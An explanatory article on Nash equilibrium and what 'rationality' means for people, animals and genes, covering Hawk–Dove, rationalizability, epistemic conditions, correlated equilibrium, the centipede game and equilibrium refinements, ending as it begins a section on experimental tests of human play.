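# Game-theoretic equilibrium as a model of rationality in people, organisms and genes

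## What is an equilibrium, and what can "rational" mean for a player?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best act for each party depends on what the others do. Elections, wage bargaining, arms races and fights between animals over food are examples. The mathematician John von Neumann laid the foundations in 1928, and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the book that brought the subject to economists. The central concept of game theory is the equilibrium, a combination of acts in which no party would gain by changing only its own act. The mathematician John Nash gave the concept its general form in 1949 and 1950.

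Nash wrote about human players. In 1973 the biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price began applying closely related mathematics to animals, and biologists now also use it for plants, microbes and genes. A gene does not deliberate, and few animals can work out what a rival expects of them. Whether an equilibrium among such players has anything to do with rationality depends on how one defines "equilibrium" and "rational".

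### Games, best responses and equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which in the simplest games is a single act. The payoff is a number that represents utility when players choose their strategies, and fitness (the expected number of surviving descendants) when they inherit them. Nash's theory covers non-cooperative games, in which players cannot make enforceable agreements.

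Biologists' standard example is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals meet over a piece of food. Each can play Hawk, which means fighting for it, or Dove, which means making a show and retreating if the other attacks. Suppose that the food is worth 2 and that an injury costs 4. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the food or suffering the injury, so each can expect (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all the food and the Dove leaves with nothing. Two Doves share. The payoffs to the row player are therefore:

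| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

The other player faces the same table from the other side.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' given strategies. The best response to Hawk is Dove, which gives 0 rather than −1, and the best response to Dove is Hawk, which gives 2 rather than 1. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. Two Hawks are not in equilibrium, because either would gain by switching to Dove, and two Doves are not, because either would gain by switching to Hawk. That leaves two equilibria in which each player picks a single act. In one, the row player plays Hawk and the column player plays Dove, and in the other the roles are reversed.

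There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's simple, or "pure", strategies. Suppose that the other player plays Hawk with probability *p*. Then the expected payoffs are:

- Hawk: −1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*
- Dove: 0 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

The two payoffs are equal when 2 − 3*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/2. At any lower *p* only Hawk is a best response, and at any higher *p* only Dove is. Nash showed that a mixed strategy can be part of an equilibrium only if every pure strategy it uses is a best response. In equilibrium, a player who mixes must therefore earn the same from Hawk and Dove, which happens only if the other player plays Hawk half the time. Since the other player is then mixing too, the first must also play Hawk half the time, and each can expect a payoff of 1/2.

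When the other player plays Hawk with probability one half, as in this equilibrium, Hawk, Dove and every mixture of them give the same expected payoff, so a player has no positive reason to choose the equilibrium mixture. At the Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the game theorist John Harsanyi pointed out that this makes the equilibrium fragile. His remedy was to assume that each player's payoffs fluctuate a little from one occasion to the next. Each player then has a definite best act every time, and the probabilities describe what the opponents believe about it. A mixed strategy may therefore describe actual randomising, other players' uncertainty, or the shares of a population in which some members always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove.

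Mixed strategies matter because some games have no other equilibrium. In matching pennies, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article, each of two players chooses one of two options. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability one half. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His 1951 proof uses a rule that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would have done better than the player's current mixture. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. In that combination, no player could do better by switching to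 a pure strategy, so it is an equilibrium.

An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Two Doves get 1 each, twice what the mixed equilibrium gives them, but this is not an equilibrium because each can gain by attacking. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed a similar case in 1838, a century before anyone had the general concept. Two proprietors sell water from mineral springs that cost nothing to run, and the price falls as their total output rises. *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium* (Streb, 2015) gives a numerical version in which each proprietor earns 8 if both restrict output to the level that maximises their joint earnings. If only one expands output, that proprietor earns 8.9 and the other 6.7. If both expand, each earns 7.1. Each proprietor earns more by expanding, whatever the other does, so both expand and earn less than if both had restricted output.

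### What the payoffs measure

In modern use, "utility" is a numerical record of a person's preferences, not a quantity of pleasure or money. If she prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome gets the higher number, and if she is indifferent between them, they get the same number. The players' rankings of the outcomes are enough to find the pure equilibria of a game.

Mixed equilibria require more information about preferences, because a player who faces a mixed strategy has to compare gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this information from how a person ranks gambles. Suppose that she can rank any two gambles, and that her rankings are transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Suppose also that her preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome, and that no outcome is so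 good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Then we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The differences between utilities reflect her preferences among gambles. In the Hawk–Dove table, the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, so a player with those utilities is indifferent between half the food for certain and an even chance of all or nothing.

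Multiplying all of one player's utilities by ten and adding five would not change the game, and the mixed equilibrium would stay at a one-half chance of Hawk. Stretching the scale unevenly does change the game. If the 2 in the table becomes 10, the ranking of the four outcomes and the two pure equilibria stay the same, but the mixed equilibrium moves to a nine-tenths chance of Hawk.

A player in this construction need not be selfish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists winning and feeling guilt, along with money, among the consequences a player may care about. If the numbers in the Hawk–Dove table are read as pounds, two people who each value the other's money as much as their own will care only about the total, which is −2 when both play Hawk and 2 in every other case. Dove against Dove is an equilibrium for them, because neither can raise the total by switching to Hawk. They maximise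 utility as strictly as two egoists would, but their different preferences make it a different game.

The theorist starts with a person's preferences and derives the numbers from them. A consistent chooser behaves *as if* she were maximising expected utility, whether or not she calculates anything. The idea can therefore be extended to creatures that cannot do sums, but it also explains less than it may seem to. To say that a person maximises her utility is to say that her choices are consistent, without explaining how she arrived at them.

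Fitness, unlike utility, is a count of expected descendants, and an organism has a fitness whether or not it prefers anything. (If payoffs are fitness, a payoff of −1 in the Hawk–Dove table means one descendant fewer than the animal would have had without the contest.) Fitness can also be compared between organisms, whereas standard game theory attaches no meaning to the statement that one player's utility is higher than another's, because each player's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Natural selection depends on comparing fitness, since a strategy spreads when its bearers leave more descendants than the bearers of other strategies do.

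### Three meanings of "rational"

*The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, sets out three meanings of "rational" that the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik labelled in 2006. In philosophy and psychology, a decision is rational if it results from appropriate reasoning (PP-rationality). Economists usually call a pattern of choices rational if it fits a stable ordering of preferences, whatever process generated it (E-rationality). In biology, behaviour is rational if it serves the animal's fitness (B-rationality).

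A person can have one of these without another. Suppose a man refuses to travel on any date that his horoscope marks as unlucky, and will always pay up to fifty pounds to change the ticket. An economist would not object to his choices, because they fit a stable ordering, but a philosopher would, because the belief behind them has no support.

Good reasons do not guarantee behaviour that serves fitness. A forager who checks each mushroom against a respected field guide is reasoning well, but if the guide contains a misprint, she may eat a poisonous mushroom and die.

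The difference between the economist's and the biologist's meanings of "rational" has had the most attention, because experimenters test animals for consistency and sometimes don't find it. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, a comment on work by Kacelnik and two colleagues, report the conclusion that conformity to the economic axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. In one case, animals occasionally choose a food source they know to be poorer, so their preferences look intransitive over a series of choices. But food sources change, and an animal that never samples the poorer one will not find out if it becomes the richer one, so the apparent lapse benefits the animal in the long run. There are also many human examples of behaviour that is consistent but not adaptive in the biologist's sense. A couple who steadily prefer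 a childless life, for instance, may be fully consistent and leave no descendants.

An economist could reply, though, that the animal in the sampling case is choosing food plus information, and that its preferences are consistent once the options are described that way. The reply is fair, but if the observer may redescribe the options after every awkward choice, no behaviour will count as inconsistent. Judging whether behaviour is E-rational therefore always depends on first deciding what the options were.

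Bhui and colleagues distinguish the irrational, which could have met the criteria for rationality but did not, from the arational, to which the criteria do not apply. A bacterium that swims towards sugar behaves in a way that serves its fitness, but it has no reasons for doing so. If the criteria concern the quality of a player's reasons, the bacterium is arational rather than irrational.

### Two ways to arrive at an equilibrium

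The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not depend on which of these meanings "rational" has. It requires only that each strategy be a best response to the others, whatever process produced them. Nash described two processes that could produce such a combination in a section on motivation and interpretation near the end of his doctoral thesis, which Princeton accepted in May 1950. Several speakers at the 1994 seminar quoted that section at length.

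One interpretation concerns rational players who meet once and know the full structure of the game. Nash asked what a "rational" prediction of their behaviour would have to satisfy. It should be unique, the players should be able to deduce and use it, and knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. Only an equilibrium can meet the last requirement. If theory predicted that both players in the Hawk–Dove game would choose Hawk, each player who believed the prediction would switch to Dove and so falsify it. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", and the Hawk–Dove game shows how much it idealises, because the game has three equilibria. The prediction that the row player will choose Hawk and the column player Dove is self-confirming, but so is the reverse. If each player chooses his part of the equilibrium that favours him, both play Hawk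 and both get −1. Only the mixed equilibrium assigns the same strategy to both players, which is some reason to single it out, but the definition of equilibrium does not exclude the other two. As the economist Eric van Damme stressed at the seminar, the argument depends on a unique solution, and many games do not have one. It also depends on what the players know about the game and about one another.

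Nash's other interpretation, which he called "mass action", requires much less reasoning from the players. It assumes that each position in the game is filled by a large population, from which participants are drawn at random for each round. They need not know the structure of the game or reason in complex ways. They only have to "accumulate empirical information" about how well each pure strategy does. Nash also assumed that the frequency of each strategy in each population is steady. If people have learned which strategies do best against those frequencies, they will use only those strategies, so the frequencies form an equilibrium. In a Hawk–Dove population where half the members always fight and half always retreat, both types earn 0.5, so neither has a reason to switch. With 60 per cent Hawks, fighting would earn 0.2 and retreating 0.4, and some Hawks would learn from experience that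 they had a reason to switch. Nash's argument shows that a steady state among well-informed participants must be an equilibrium, but not that a population will reach a steady state.

The mathematician Harold Kuhn, who chaired the seminar, said that neither interpretation appears in any other publication by Nash, and Streb suspects that editors left them out to save space. Streb does find a trace of the rationalistic reading in Nash's 1950 article on bargaining, which mentions the "rational expectations" of the two sides. According to the economist Jörgen Weibull, who also spoke at the seminar, the rationalistic reading became standard, while mass action remained largely unknown until shortly before it took place. When Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, a strategy that protects a population against rare invaders, they did not at first notice how close it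 was to Nash's equilibrium. Kuhn and colleagues record that game theorists of the time thought of mixed strategies as deliberate randomising.

The omission mattered in economics too, because the two interpretations together answer an old complaint against Cournot. He had explained how the two spring owners reach equilibrium by letting each respond in turn to the other's latest output. If the price is 8 minus total output, which fits Streb's figures, an owner's best response is to subtract the rival's output from 8 and produce half the remainder. Starting from a single owner who produces 4, a newcomer answers with 2, the first owner moves to 3, the newcomer moves to 2.5, and the outputs approach 2.67 each. Critics found this absurdly short-sighted, because each owner keeps treating the rival's output as fixed even though it changes every round. Streb argues that the critics assumed the owners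 had knowledge that Cournot never gave them. Owners who know the demand for water can work out 2.67 at once, but those who don't have little choice but to use trial and error, and it isn't foolish for them to do so.

The economist Ken Binmore gave the two routes the names now in use. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he complained that one could easily list at least ten rival notions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one for games in which a move may reveal information. In his terms, players reach an equilibrium *eductively* by reasoning about the game and each other. They reach it *evolutively* if economic, social or biological pressure moves their behaviour towards it over time, even though they may not clearly understand what is going on. Evolutive processes include trial-and-error learning as well as natural selection, so the distinction is not between humans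 and other organisms.

The difference shows in games with several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each if both pursue a stag. A hunter who pursues it alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does. There is one equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. Two strangers may reason perfectly and still be unable to deduce which one the other expects. In a large population where a share *q* of the members hunt stag, stag earns 2*q* on average and hare earns 1, so members who learn from experience will shift towards stag if more than half already hunt it and towards hare if fewer do. The equilibrium they reach therefore depends on how the population behaved in the past.

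## What must reasoning players know to reach an equilibrium?

Two strangers in the stag hunt cannot deduce which equilibrium to play, because there are two good candidates. Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, published independently in 1984, show that rational players can also fail to deduce the equilibrium of a game that has only one.

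### What common knowledge of rationality leaves open

In this literature, a player is rational if she maximises her expected utility given her beliefs. Bernheim also assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the others are rational, each knows that the others know this, and so on. Mutual knowledge requires only that everyone knows the fact. In his example game, Rowena picks a row and Colin picks a column. Each cell lists Rowena's payoff first.

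| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **a₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **a₃** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only equilibrium, even with mixed strategies, is a₂ against b₂, which gives each player 3. Rowena can also justify a₁, which is her best response if she expects b₃. She can expect b₃ if she thinks that Colin expects a₃, and he could expect a₃ if he thought that she expected b₁. She would expect b₁ if she thought he expected a₁, which brings the chain back to its start, so it can repeat forever without requiring anyone to act irrationally. Strategies that can be justified this way are called rationalizable, and here all six are. If Rowena plays a₁ and Colin plays b₁, she gets nothing because she was wrong about what he would play, but she was not irrational. Bernheim adds that if Rowena plays only a₁ or a₃, Colin plays only b₁ or b₃, and they are equally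 good at outguessing each other, each will average 3.5, which is more than the equilibrium gives them.

Common knowledge of rationality does exclude some strategies. In the full version of Bernheim's game, each player has a fourth strategy. Rowena's a₄ makes sense only if she thinks Colin might play b₄, but no belief about Rowena could make b₄ his best response. Since she knows that he is rational, she assigns b₄ zero probability and will not play a₄. In two-player games, the strategies consistent with common knowledge of rationality are those that remain after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, does better whatever the opponent does. Each round of deletion may leave other strategies dominated in the smaller game, so the process continues until no dominated strategies remain.

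How much this procedure deletes depends on the game. In Cournot's example of two spring owners, it leaves only the equilibrium output. Each owner's best response is to subtract the rival's output from 8 and produce half the remainder, so no belief can justify producing more than 4. An owner who knows that the rival is rational therefore expects at most 4 and produces at least 2. An owner who knows that the rival has reasoned this far expects at least 2 and produces at most 3. Further rounds of reasoning narrow the range to the equilibrium output of 2.67. In the Hawk–Dove game and the stag hunt, the procedure deletes nothing, because each act is the best response to something the other player might do.

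Bernheim concluded that equilibrium play is a psychological hypothesis. People may all expect an equilibrium because it seems obvious, but rationality does not require them to. Nash's argument that a prediction known to all the players must be an equilibrium does not show otherwise, because it assumes that the players share a prediction.

### What the players have to know about each other

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the least that players must know or believe for equilibrium to follow. They use "know" to mean "assign probability 1 to". They first observe that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definitions, because each player's choice is the best one given her beliefs, and her beliefs about the other choices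 are correct.

The observation does not require anyone to know that anyone else is rational. Aumann and Brandenburger show this with a game in which Rowena and Colin get 2 each if they play C and c, 1 each if they play D and d, and nothing otherwise. Each player is one of three types, and a player's type determines both what they do and what they believe. The letter in a type's name is the act that type plays. The table shows how likely each pair of types is, and each player knows only their own type.

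| | c₁ | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C₁** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **D₁** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **D₂** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Suppose Rowena is type D₂ and Colin is type d₂. Rowena thinks Colin is equally likely to be d₁ or d₂. Both types play d, so she knows he will play d, and her best response is D. Colin knows in the same way that she will play D, so he plays d, and they are in equilibrium. But a Colin of type d₁ would be irrational, because he would think C and D equally likely and still play d, for an expected payoff of ½, when c would give him 1. The players are therefore in equilibrium even though Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is irrational. Both would prefer the other pure equilibrium, C and c.

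Knowing what another player will do is a strong requirement, and in matching pennies two rational players could not both meet it, because the one about to lose would switch. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore interpret a mixed strategy much as Harsanyi did. Each player makes a definite choice, and the mixed strategy describes the other player's uncertainty about that choice. They call this uncertainty a conjecture.

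Their Theorem A covers two players. If both know the payoffs, and each knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs and her conjecture, and he knows that she is rational, so any act he thinks she might choose must be a best response to her conjecture. The same argument applies to the acts she thinks he might choose. The two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, therefore use only best responses to each other, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires.

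The Hawk–Dove game illustrates the theorem. Suppose Colin thought that Rowena would play Hawk with probability 0.6. His only best response would be Dove. Rowena, knowing his conjecture and that he is rational, would be certain that he would play Dove, so her only best response would be Hawk. But Colin knows all this about her, so he could not still believe that the probability was 0.6. If each player thinks the other equally likely to play Hawk or Dove, this contradiction does not arise, because both acts are then equally good. Under the theorem, the players' conjectures form an equilibrium, but their acts need not. Two players with these conjectures may both play Hawk and get −1 each.

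These assumptions also rule out Bernheim's cycle. If Rowena expects Colin to play b₃ and he knows this, he expects her to play a₁, so he plays b₁. But if she knows that he expects a₁, she cannot expect him to play b₃.

Theorem A does not assume common knowledge, which many economists had thought essential to equilibrium. Aumann had written in 1987 that a common-knowledge assumption "underlies all of game theory", but he and Brandenburger withdrew the claim in their 1995 paper. They still had to defend the assumption that one player can know another's conjecture. Their example is a woman buying a car who knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what they show. She therefore knows what he expects of her, though he may not know that she knows. They admit that the story has "its pros and cons". It depends on her belonging to a population whose behaviour someone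 has recorded, so her knowledge comes from observation and could not have come from reasoning about the game.

With three or more players, two of them may disagree about a third, and a player may think that the choices of two others are connected. Theorem B therefore makes stronger assumptions, namely that the players' conjectures are common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. If the players also know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational, they all agree about what each player is likely to do, and the agreed conjectures form an equilibrium.

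Aumann and Brandenburger use an example with a third player, Matt, to show why their result needs a common prior. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and Matt bets on them. If he chooses West, he gets 3 when their choices match and nothing when they differ. If he chooses East, he gets 2 either way. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails. Matt thinks the same about each of them, but he puts the chance of a match at three-quarters. West is then worth 2¼ to him, so he chooses it. All three players are rational, and their rationality and conjectures are common knowledge. Yet in the only equilibrium there is an even chance of a match, West is worth 1½, and Matt chooses East. Nothing Matt has learned explains why he thinks a match is more likely than Rowena and Colin do, so the three do not share a prior. In another example the players do have a common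 prior, but their conjectures are mutual knowledge to any finite number of levels without being common knowledge, and the result fails again.

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, emphasize a simpler version. If the players agree about one another and treat the others' choices as independent, mutual knowledge is enough for equilibrium with any number of players. Aumann and Brandenburger had mentioned this result but thought it of limited interest, because it assumes the agreement they wanted to derive.

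These conditions are sufficient for equilibrium, but none is necessary. Players who know hardly anything about each other can still "blunder" into an equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger put it. A population that has learned by trial and error may also be in equilibrium without any of this knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger's examples show that the theorems fail if one simply drops an assumption. But according to *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023), Barelli (2009), Hellman (2013), and Bach and Tsakas (2014) all reached the same conclusions with somewhat less common knowledge.

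Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, ask which acts are "plausible" for each player in a game and in every smaller game made by removing acts. They impose two conditions. First, a single belief about the opponent must make all of a player's plausible acts best responses, whereas rationalizability allows a different belief for each act. In Bernheim's game, no single belief makes both a₁ and a₃ best responses, because tossing a coin between them gives Rowena 3.5, 2 or 3.5, depending on the column, while a₂ gives her 5, 3 or 5. Second, plausible acts must stay plausible when the implausible ones are removed. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the only acts that meet both conditions are those used in the equilibrium.

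This result assumes less about what the players know, since neither has to know that the other is rational. But they must still share an understanding of which acts are plausible. The result also doesn't determine how often a player uses each act. It works so neatly because almost all zero-sum games have a single equilibrium. In a coordination game like Rowena and Colin's, Brandl and Brandt's conditions allow any of the three equilibria, and in some games no assignment of plausible acts meets them.

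### Correlated equilibrium and the common prior

Matt expected a connection between two choices that Rowena and Colin made separately. Sometimes it is reasonable to expect one, because people can act on a shared signal. Suppose Rowena and Colin see the same coin toss before playing the Hawk–Dove game. If it lands heads, Rowena plays Hawk and Colin plays Dove, and if it lands tails, they swap. Neither can gain by departing from this arrangement, and each has an expected payoff of 1, twice that of the mixed equilibrium.

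Aumann had generalised this idea in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a chance device selects a combination of acts, and each player is told only her own part. No player can expect to gain by disobeying, given what her instruction reveals about the others' instructions. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, gives an example with different Hawk–Dove payoffs, in which two Doves get 4 each, a Hawk gets 5 and the Dove it meets gets 1, and two Hawks get 0 each. The device never selects two Hawks and selects each of the other three combinations with probability one third. A player told to play Hawk knows that the other will play Dove, so she gets 5 by obeying and would get 4 by disobeying. A player told to play Dove thinks the other equally likely to play Hawk or Dove, so she expects 2.5 from either act and has no reason to disobey. On average each player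 gets 3⅓, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium and 3 if a public coin toss decides between the two pure equilibria.

In 1987 Aumann argued that correlated equilibrium, rather than Nash equilibrium, expresses rationality in a game. His Bayesian players assign probabilities to everything they are uncertain about, including one another's choices, and maximise expected utility. A "state of the world" describes everything relevant, including what each player knows and does. Aumann proved that if the players are rational in every state and have a common prior over the states, the probabilities of their combinations of acts form a correlated equilibrium. No actual device is needed to correlate their acts. Each player knows her own act, which is a best response given her information. If we pool all the states in which she chooses that act, it is still a best response on average, as the definition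 of correlated equilibrium requires.

This theorem depends heavily on the common prior. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, review a result by Brandenburger and Dekel showing that if players may have different priors, the theorem allows every rationalizable strategy. Its conclusion is then no stronger than Bernheim and Pearce's.

Bernheim's game shows the difference a common prior makes. Compared with a₂, Rowena's a₁ earns 2 more against b₃ but 5 less against b₁. She will therefore play a₁ only if b₃ is at least two and a half times as likely as b₁, so the corner (a₁, b₃) must be at least two and a half times as likely as the corner (a₁, b₁). For Colin to play b₁, (a₁, b₁) must be at least two and a half times as likely as (a₃, b₁). By the same reasoning, (a₃, b₁) must be at least two and a half times as likely as (a₃, b₃), and (a₃, b₃) at least two and a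 half times as likely as (a₁, b₃), the first corner. If the players share one set of probabilities, all four corners must therefore have probability zero, and only a₂ and b₂ remain. The cycle of beliefs that supported the other strategies is possible only if the players disagree for no reason that either could give.

Researchers disagree about whether people should have a common prior. Aumann argues that people with the same information would have the same beliefs, so any difference between their beliefs must come from a difference in information. Dekel and Gul accept this where there was an earlier stage at which everyone had the same information. For example, two oil companies might start from the same published surveys and then each take one soil sample. In most games there was no such stage, and the theorist constructs the "states" afterwards from the players' beliefs about each other's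 beliefs. Justifying correlated equilibrium would require an earlier stage at which a player did not yet know her own strategy, or perhaps even whether she was rational, and Dekel and Gul doubt that anyone has ever been in that position. They also have doubts about Theorem A, because it requires players to know each other's conjectures, and "serious doubts" about the case for Nash equilibrium with more than two players. Hédoin likewise finds Aumann's defence purely formal. In the decision theory Aumann builds on, a person assigns probabilities to things she does not choose, but Aumann's states also include her own choice.

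Aumann's theorem also assumes that players are certain of their own beliefs. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives a counterexample without this assumption, using three equally likely states. The row player plays "up" in the first and third states and "down" in the second. The column player recognises the second state when he is in it, but he cannot rule it out when he is in either of the others. If he were certain of his own beliefs, he could rule it out, because he would know if he were in it. He plays "left" in every state, and this is always the best response to his beliefs in that state. But he overestimates how often he is in the second state. Over all three states, "left" earns him 1 on average and "right" would have earned him 4/3, so the result is not a correlated equilibrium.

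### A move that should not have happened

When players move in turn, they can learn about each other during the game, which makes common knowledge of rationality problematic. The standard example is the centipede game. In a short version, Rowena moves first, then Colin, then Rowena again. On each turn, the player either takes, which ends the game, or passes.

| How the game ends | Rowena gets | Colin gets |
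|---|---|---|
| Rowena takes at the first move | 1 | 0 |
| Colin takes at the second move | 0 | 2 |
| Rowena takes at the third move | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody takes | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. Rowena would take at the third move, because 3 is more than 2. Colin would foresee this and take at the second move, because 2 is more than 1. Rowena foresees that too, so she takes at the first move and gets 1, although both players would be better off if they reached the third move.

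The difficulty is in Colin's part of the argument. He moves only if Rowena has passed, but according to the argument a rational Rowena would not pass, so it is unclear what he should believe about her if she does. If he thinks there is more than a one-third chance that she will pass again, he does better to pass himself. If Rowena expects him to pass for this reason, it is rational for her to pass at the first move.

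Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome. His definition of rationality applies at every point in the game, including points the players will never reach. Colin must have a plan for the second move, and he is irrational if he knows another plan would do better there. Rowena's pass at the first move does not change what he knows about her behaviour at the third. Dekel and Gul say that definitions of this kind have an "ignore the past" feature.

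Binmore thought that past moves could not be ignored. Whether it is rational for Rowena to take depends on what Colin would conclude if she passed, and we cannot work that out from the assumption that she is rational, because it implies that she does not pass. He therefore considered the standard model of a game incomplete. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker similarly concluded in 1994 that a model must also specify how each player would revise their beliefs if something surprised them.

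The economist Philip Reny proved in 1993 that, except in a rare class of games, the players' rationality cannot be common certainty at every relevant point. Certainty here means belief with probability 1, which can be false, unlike knowledge in Aumann's model. In the centipede game, for example, if rationality were still common certainty at the second move, Colin would be sure to take, and Rowena, if she was certain of this, would have taken at the first move.

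One can still assume that rationality is common certainty at the start of the game. Dekel and Gul think this is the most natural assumption, and it permits more outcomes than backward induction does. Colin may start out certain that Rowena will take. If she passes, he may then believe anything about her, including that she will pass again, so it can be rational for him to plan to pass. Rowena may guess his plan, pass at the first move and take at the third. Both are then rational, and both were certain of each other's rationality when the game began.

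These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what Colin believes after a surprise. Aumann's assumption is reasonable if Rowena passed by mistake, since a slip is no evidence of what she will do next. It is harder to accept in a long centipede game when the other player has already passed ten times. Hillas and Kohlberg defend a modified backward induction, in which players keep believing in each other's rationality unless they see compelling evidence against it.

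### Too many equilibria

The economist Reinhard Selten used the idea of a slip to deal with another problem, that some equilibria depend on threats no one would carry out. Hillas and Kohlberg give an example. Rowena can stay out, which gives her 2 and Colin 5, or she can enter. If she enters, Colin can either share, which gives her 4 and him 1, or fight, which gives both of them nothing. It is an equilibrium for Rowena to stay out and for Colin to plan to fight. She stays out because he plans to fight, and as long as she stays out, the plan doesn't lower his payoff. But if she did enter, he would share, because he would get 1 instead of nothing.

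In 1965 Selten proposed accepting an equilibrium only if its strategies are also in equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game that remains after some moves. This condition, called subgame perfection, rules out the threat to fight. In 1975 he proposed another test, which game theorists call the trembling hand. Every player is given a tiny chance of making any possible move by mistake, and an equilibrium passes only if its strategies are still best responses when such mistakes are possible. If Rowena has a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering by accident, Colin's expected payoff is higher if he plans to share than if he plans to fight. Economists call such tests refinements.

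Refinements remove equilibria that depend on foolish plans, but they often leave more than one. In the game where Rowena and Colin get 2 each from C and c and 1 each from D and d, suppose that Colin means to play d but plays c by mistake one time in a hundred. D then gives Rowena 0.99 and C gives her 0.02, so the worse equilibrium easily survives small mistakes. All three equilibria of the Hawk–Dove game survive them too. Hillas and Kohlberg consider a coordination game in which one pure equilibrium gives each player 10 and the other gives each player 1. They find the second unintuitive but "quite self-enforcing", and they treat the choice between such equilibria as a separate problem, equilibrium selection. Harsanyi and Selten published a theory in 1988 that selects a single equilibrium in every game, but Hillas and Kohlberg reject several of its principles.

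Refinements can also conflict with common sense, or with themselves. The result of deleting dominated strategies can depend on the order of deletion, even though it seems reasonable to ignore any strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game in which Rowena has one good row and two bad ones. Colin gets nothing from either column if she plays the good row. He gets 1 from choosing left if she plays the first bad row, and 1 from choosing right if she plays the second. If we delete the second bad row first, right is never better for him than left and sometimes worse, so we delete right. If we delete the first bad row first, we delete left instead. Colin's best choice depends on which of Rowena's mistakes he considers more likely, which the payoffs do not determine.

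The case for refinements also depends on how sure the players are about the game itself. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine showed in 1988 that if players are as uncertain about the payoffs as they are about each other's choices, any Nash equilibrium can be self-enforcing. In the entry game, Rowena may reasonably stay out if she suspects that Colin would prefer to fight.

People often coordinate using information that the payoffs leave out, such as the names of the strategies or the players' past experience. The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome that stands out for such reasons a focal point. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainstream game theory has never built focal points into its formal structure, because what stands out depends on the players' culture and background. Bernheim takes up Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New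 York but cannot communicate. Natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, so two natives will usually find each other, and so will two tourists. But if a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows what the other is, neither place is obvious.

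## How closely do people follow equilibrium predictions?

Rational players can fail to play an equilibrium, and players who reason badly can still play one, so we have to observe people to find out how often they do. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a very large test. The researchers generated 2,416 games in which each of two players chooses between two acts (1,208 payoff tables, each seen from both sides). They recruited 4,900 Americans online, and the 4,673 who finished made 93,460 decisions. Each participant played 20 games, with a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end, when they were paid one cent per point for one randomly chosen game.

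### First attempts at unfamiliar games

One of the games had these payoffs, in points, with Rowena's first:

| | Colin plays C | Colin plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena plays A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **Rowena plays B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

Colin never does worse with C than with D, and Rowena's best response to C is B, so the only pure equilibrium is for Rowena to choose B and Colin to choose C. A theorist who relies on this equilibrium will predict that everyone in Rowena's position chooses B.

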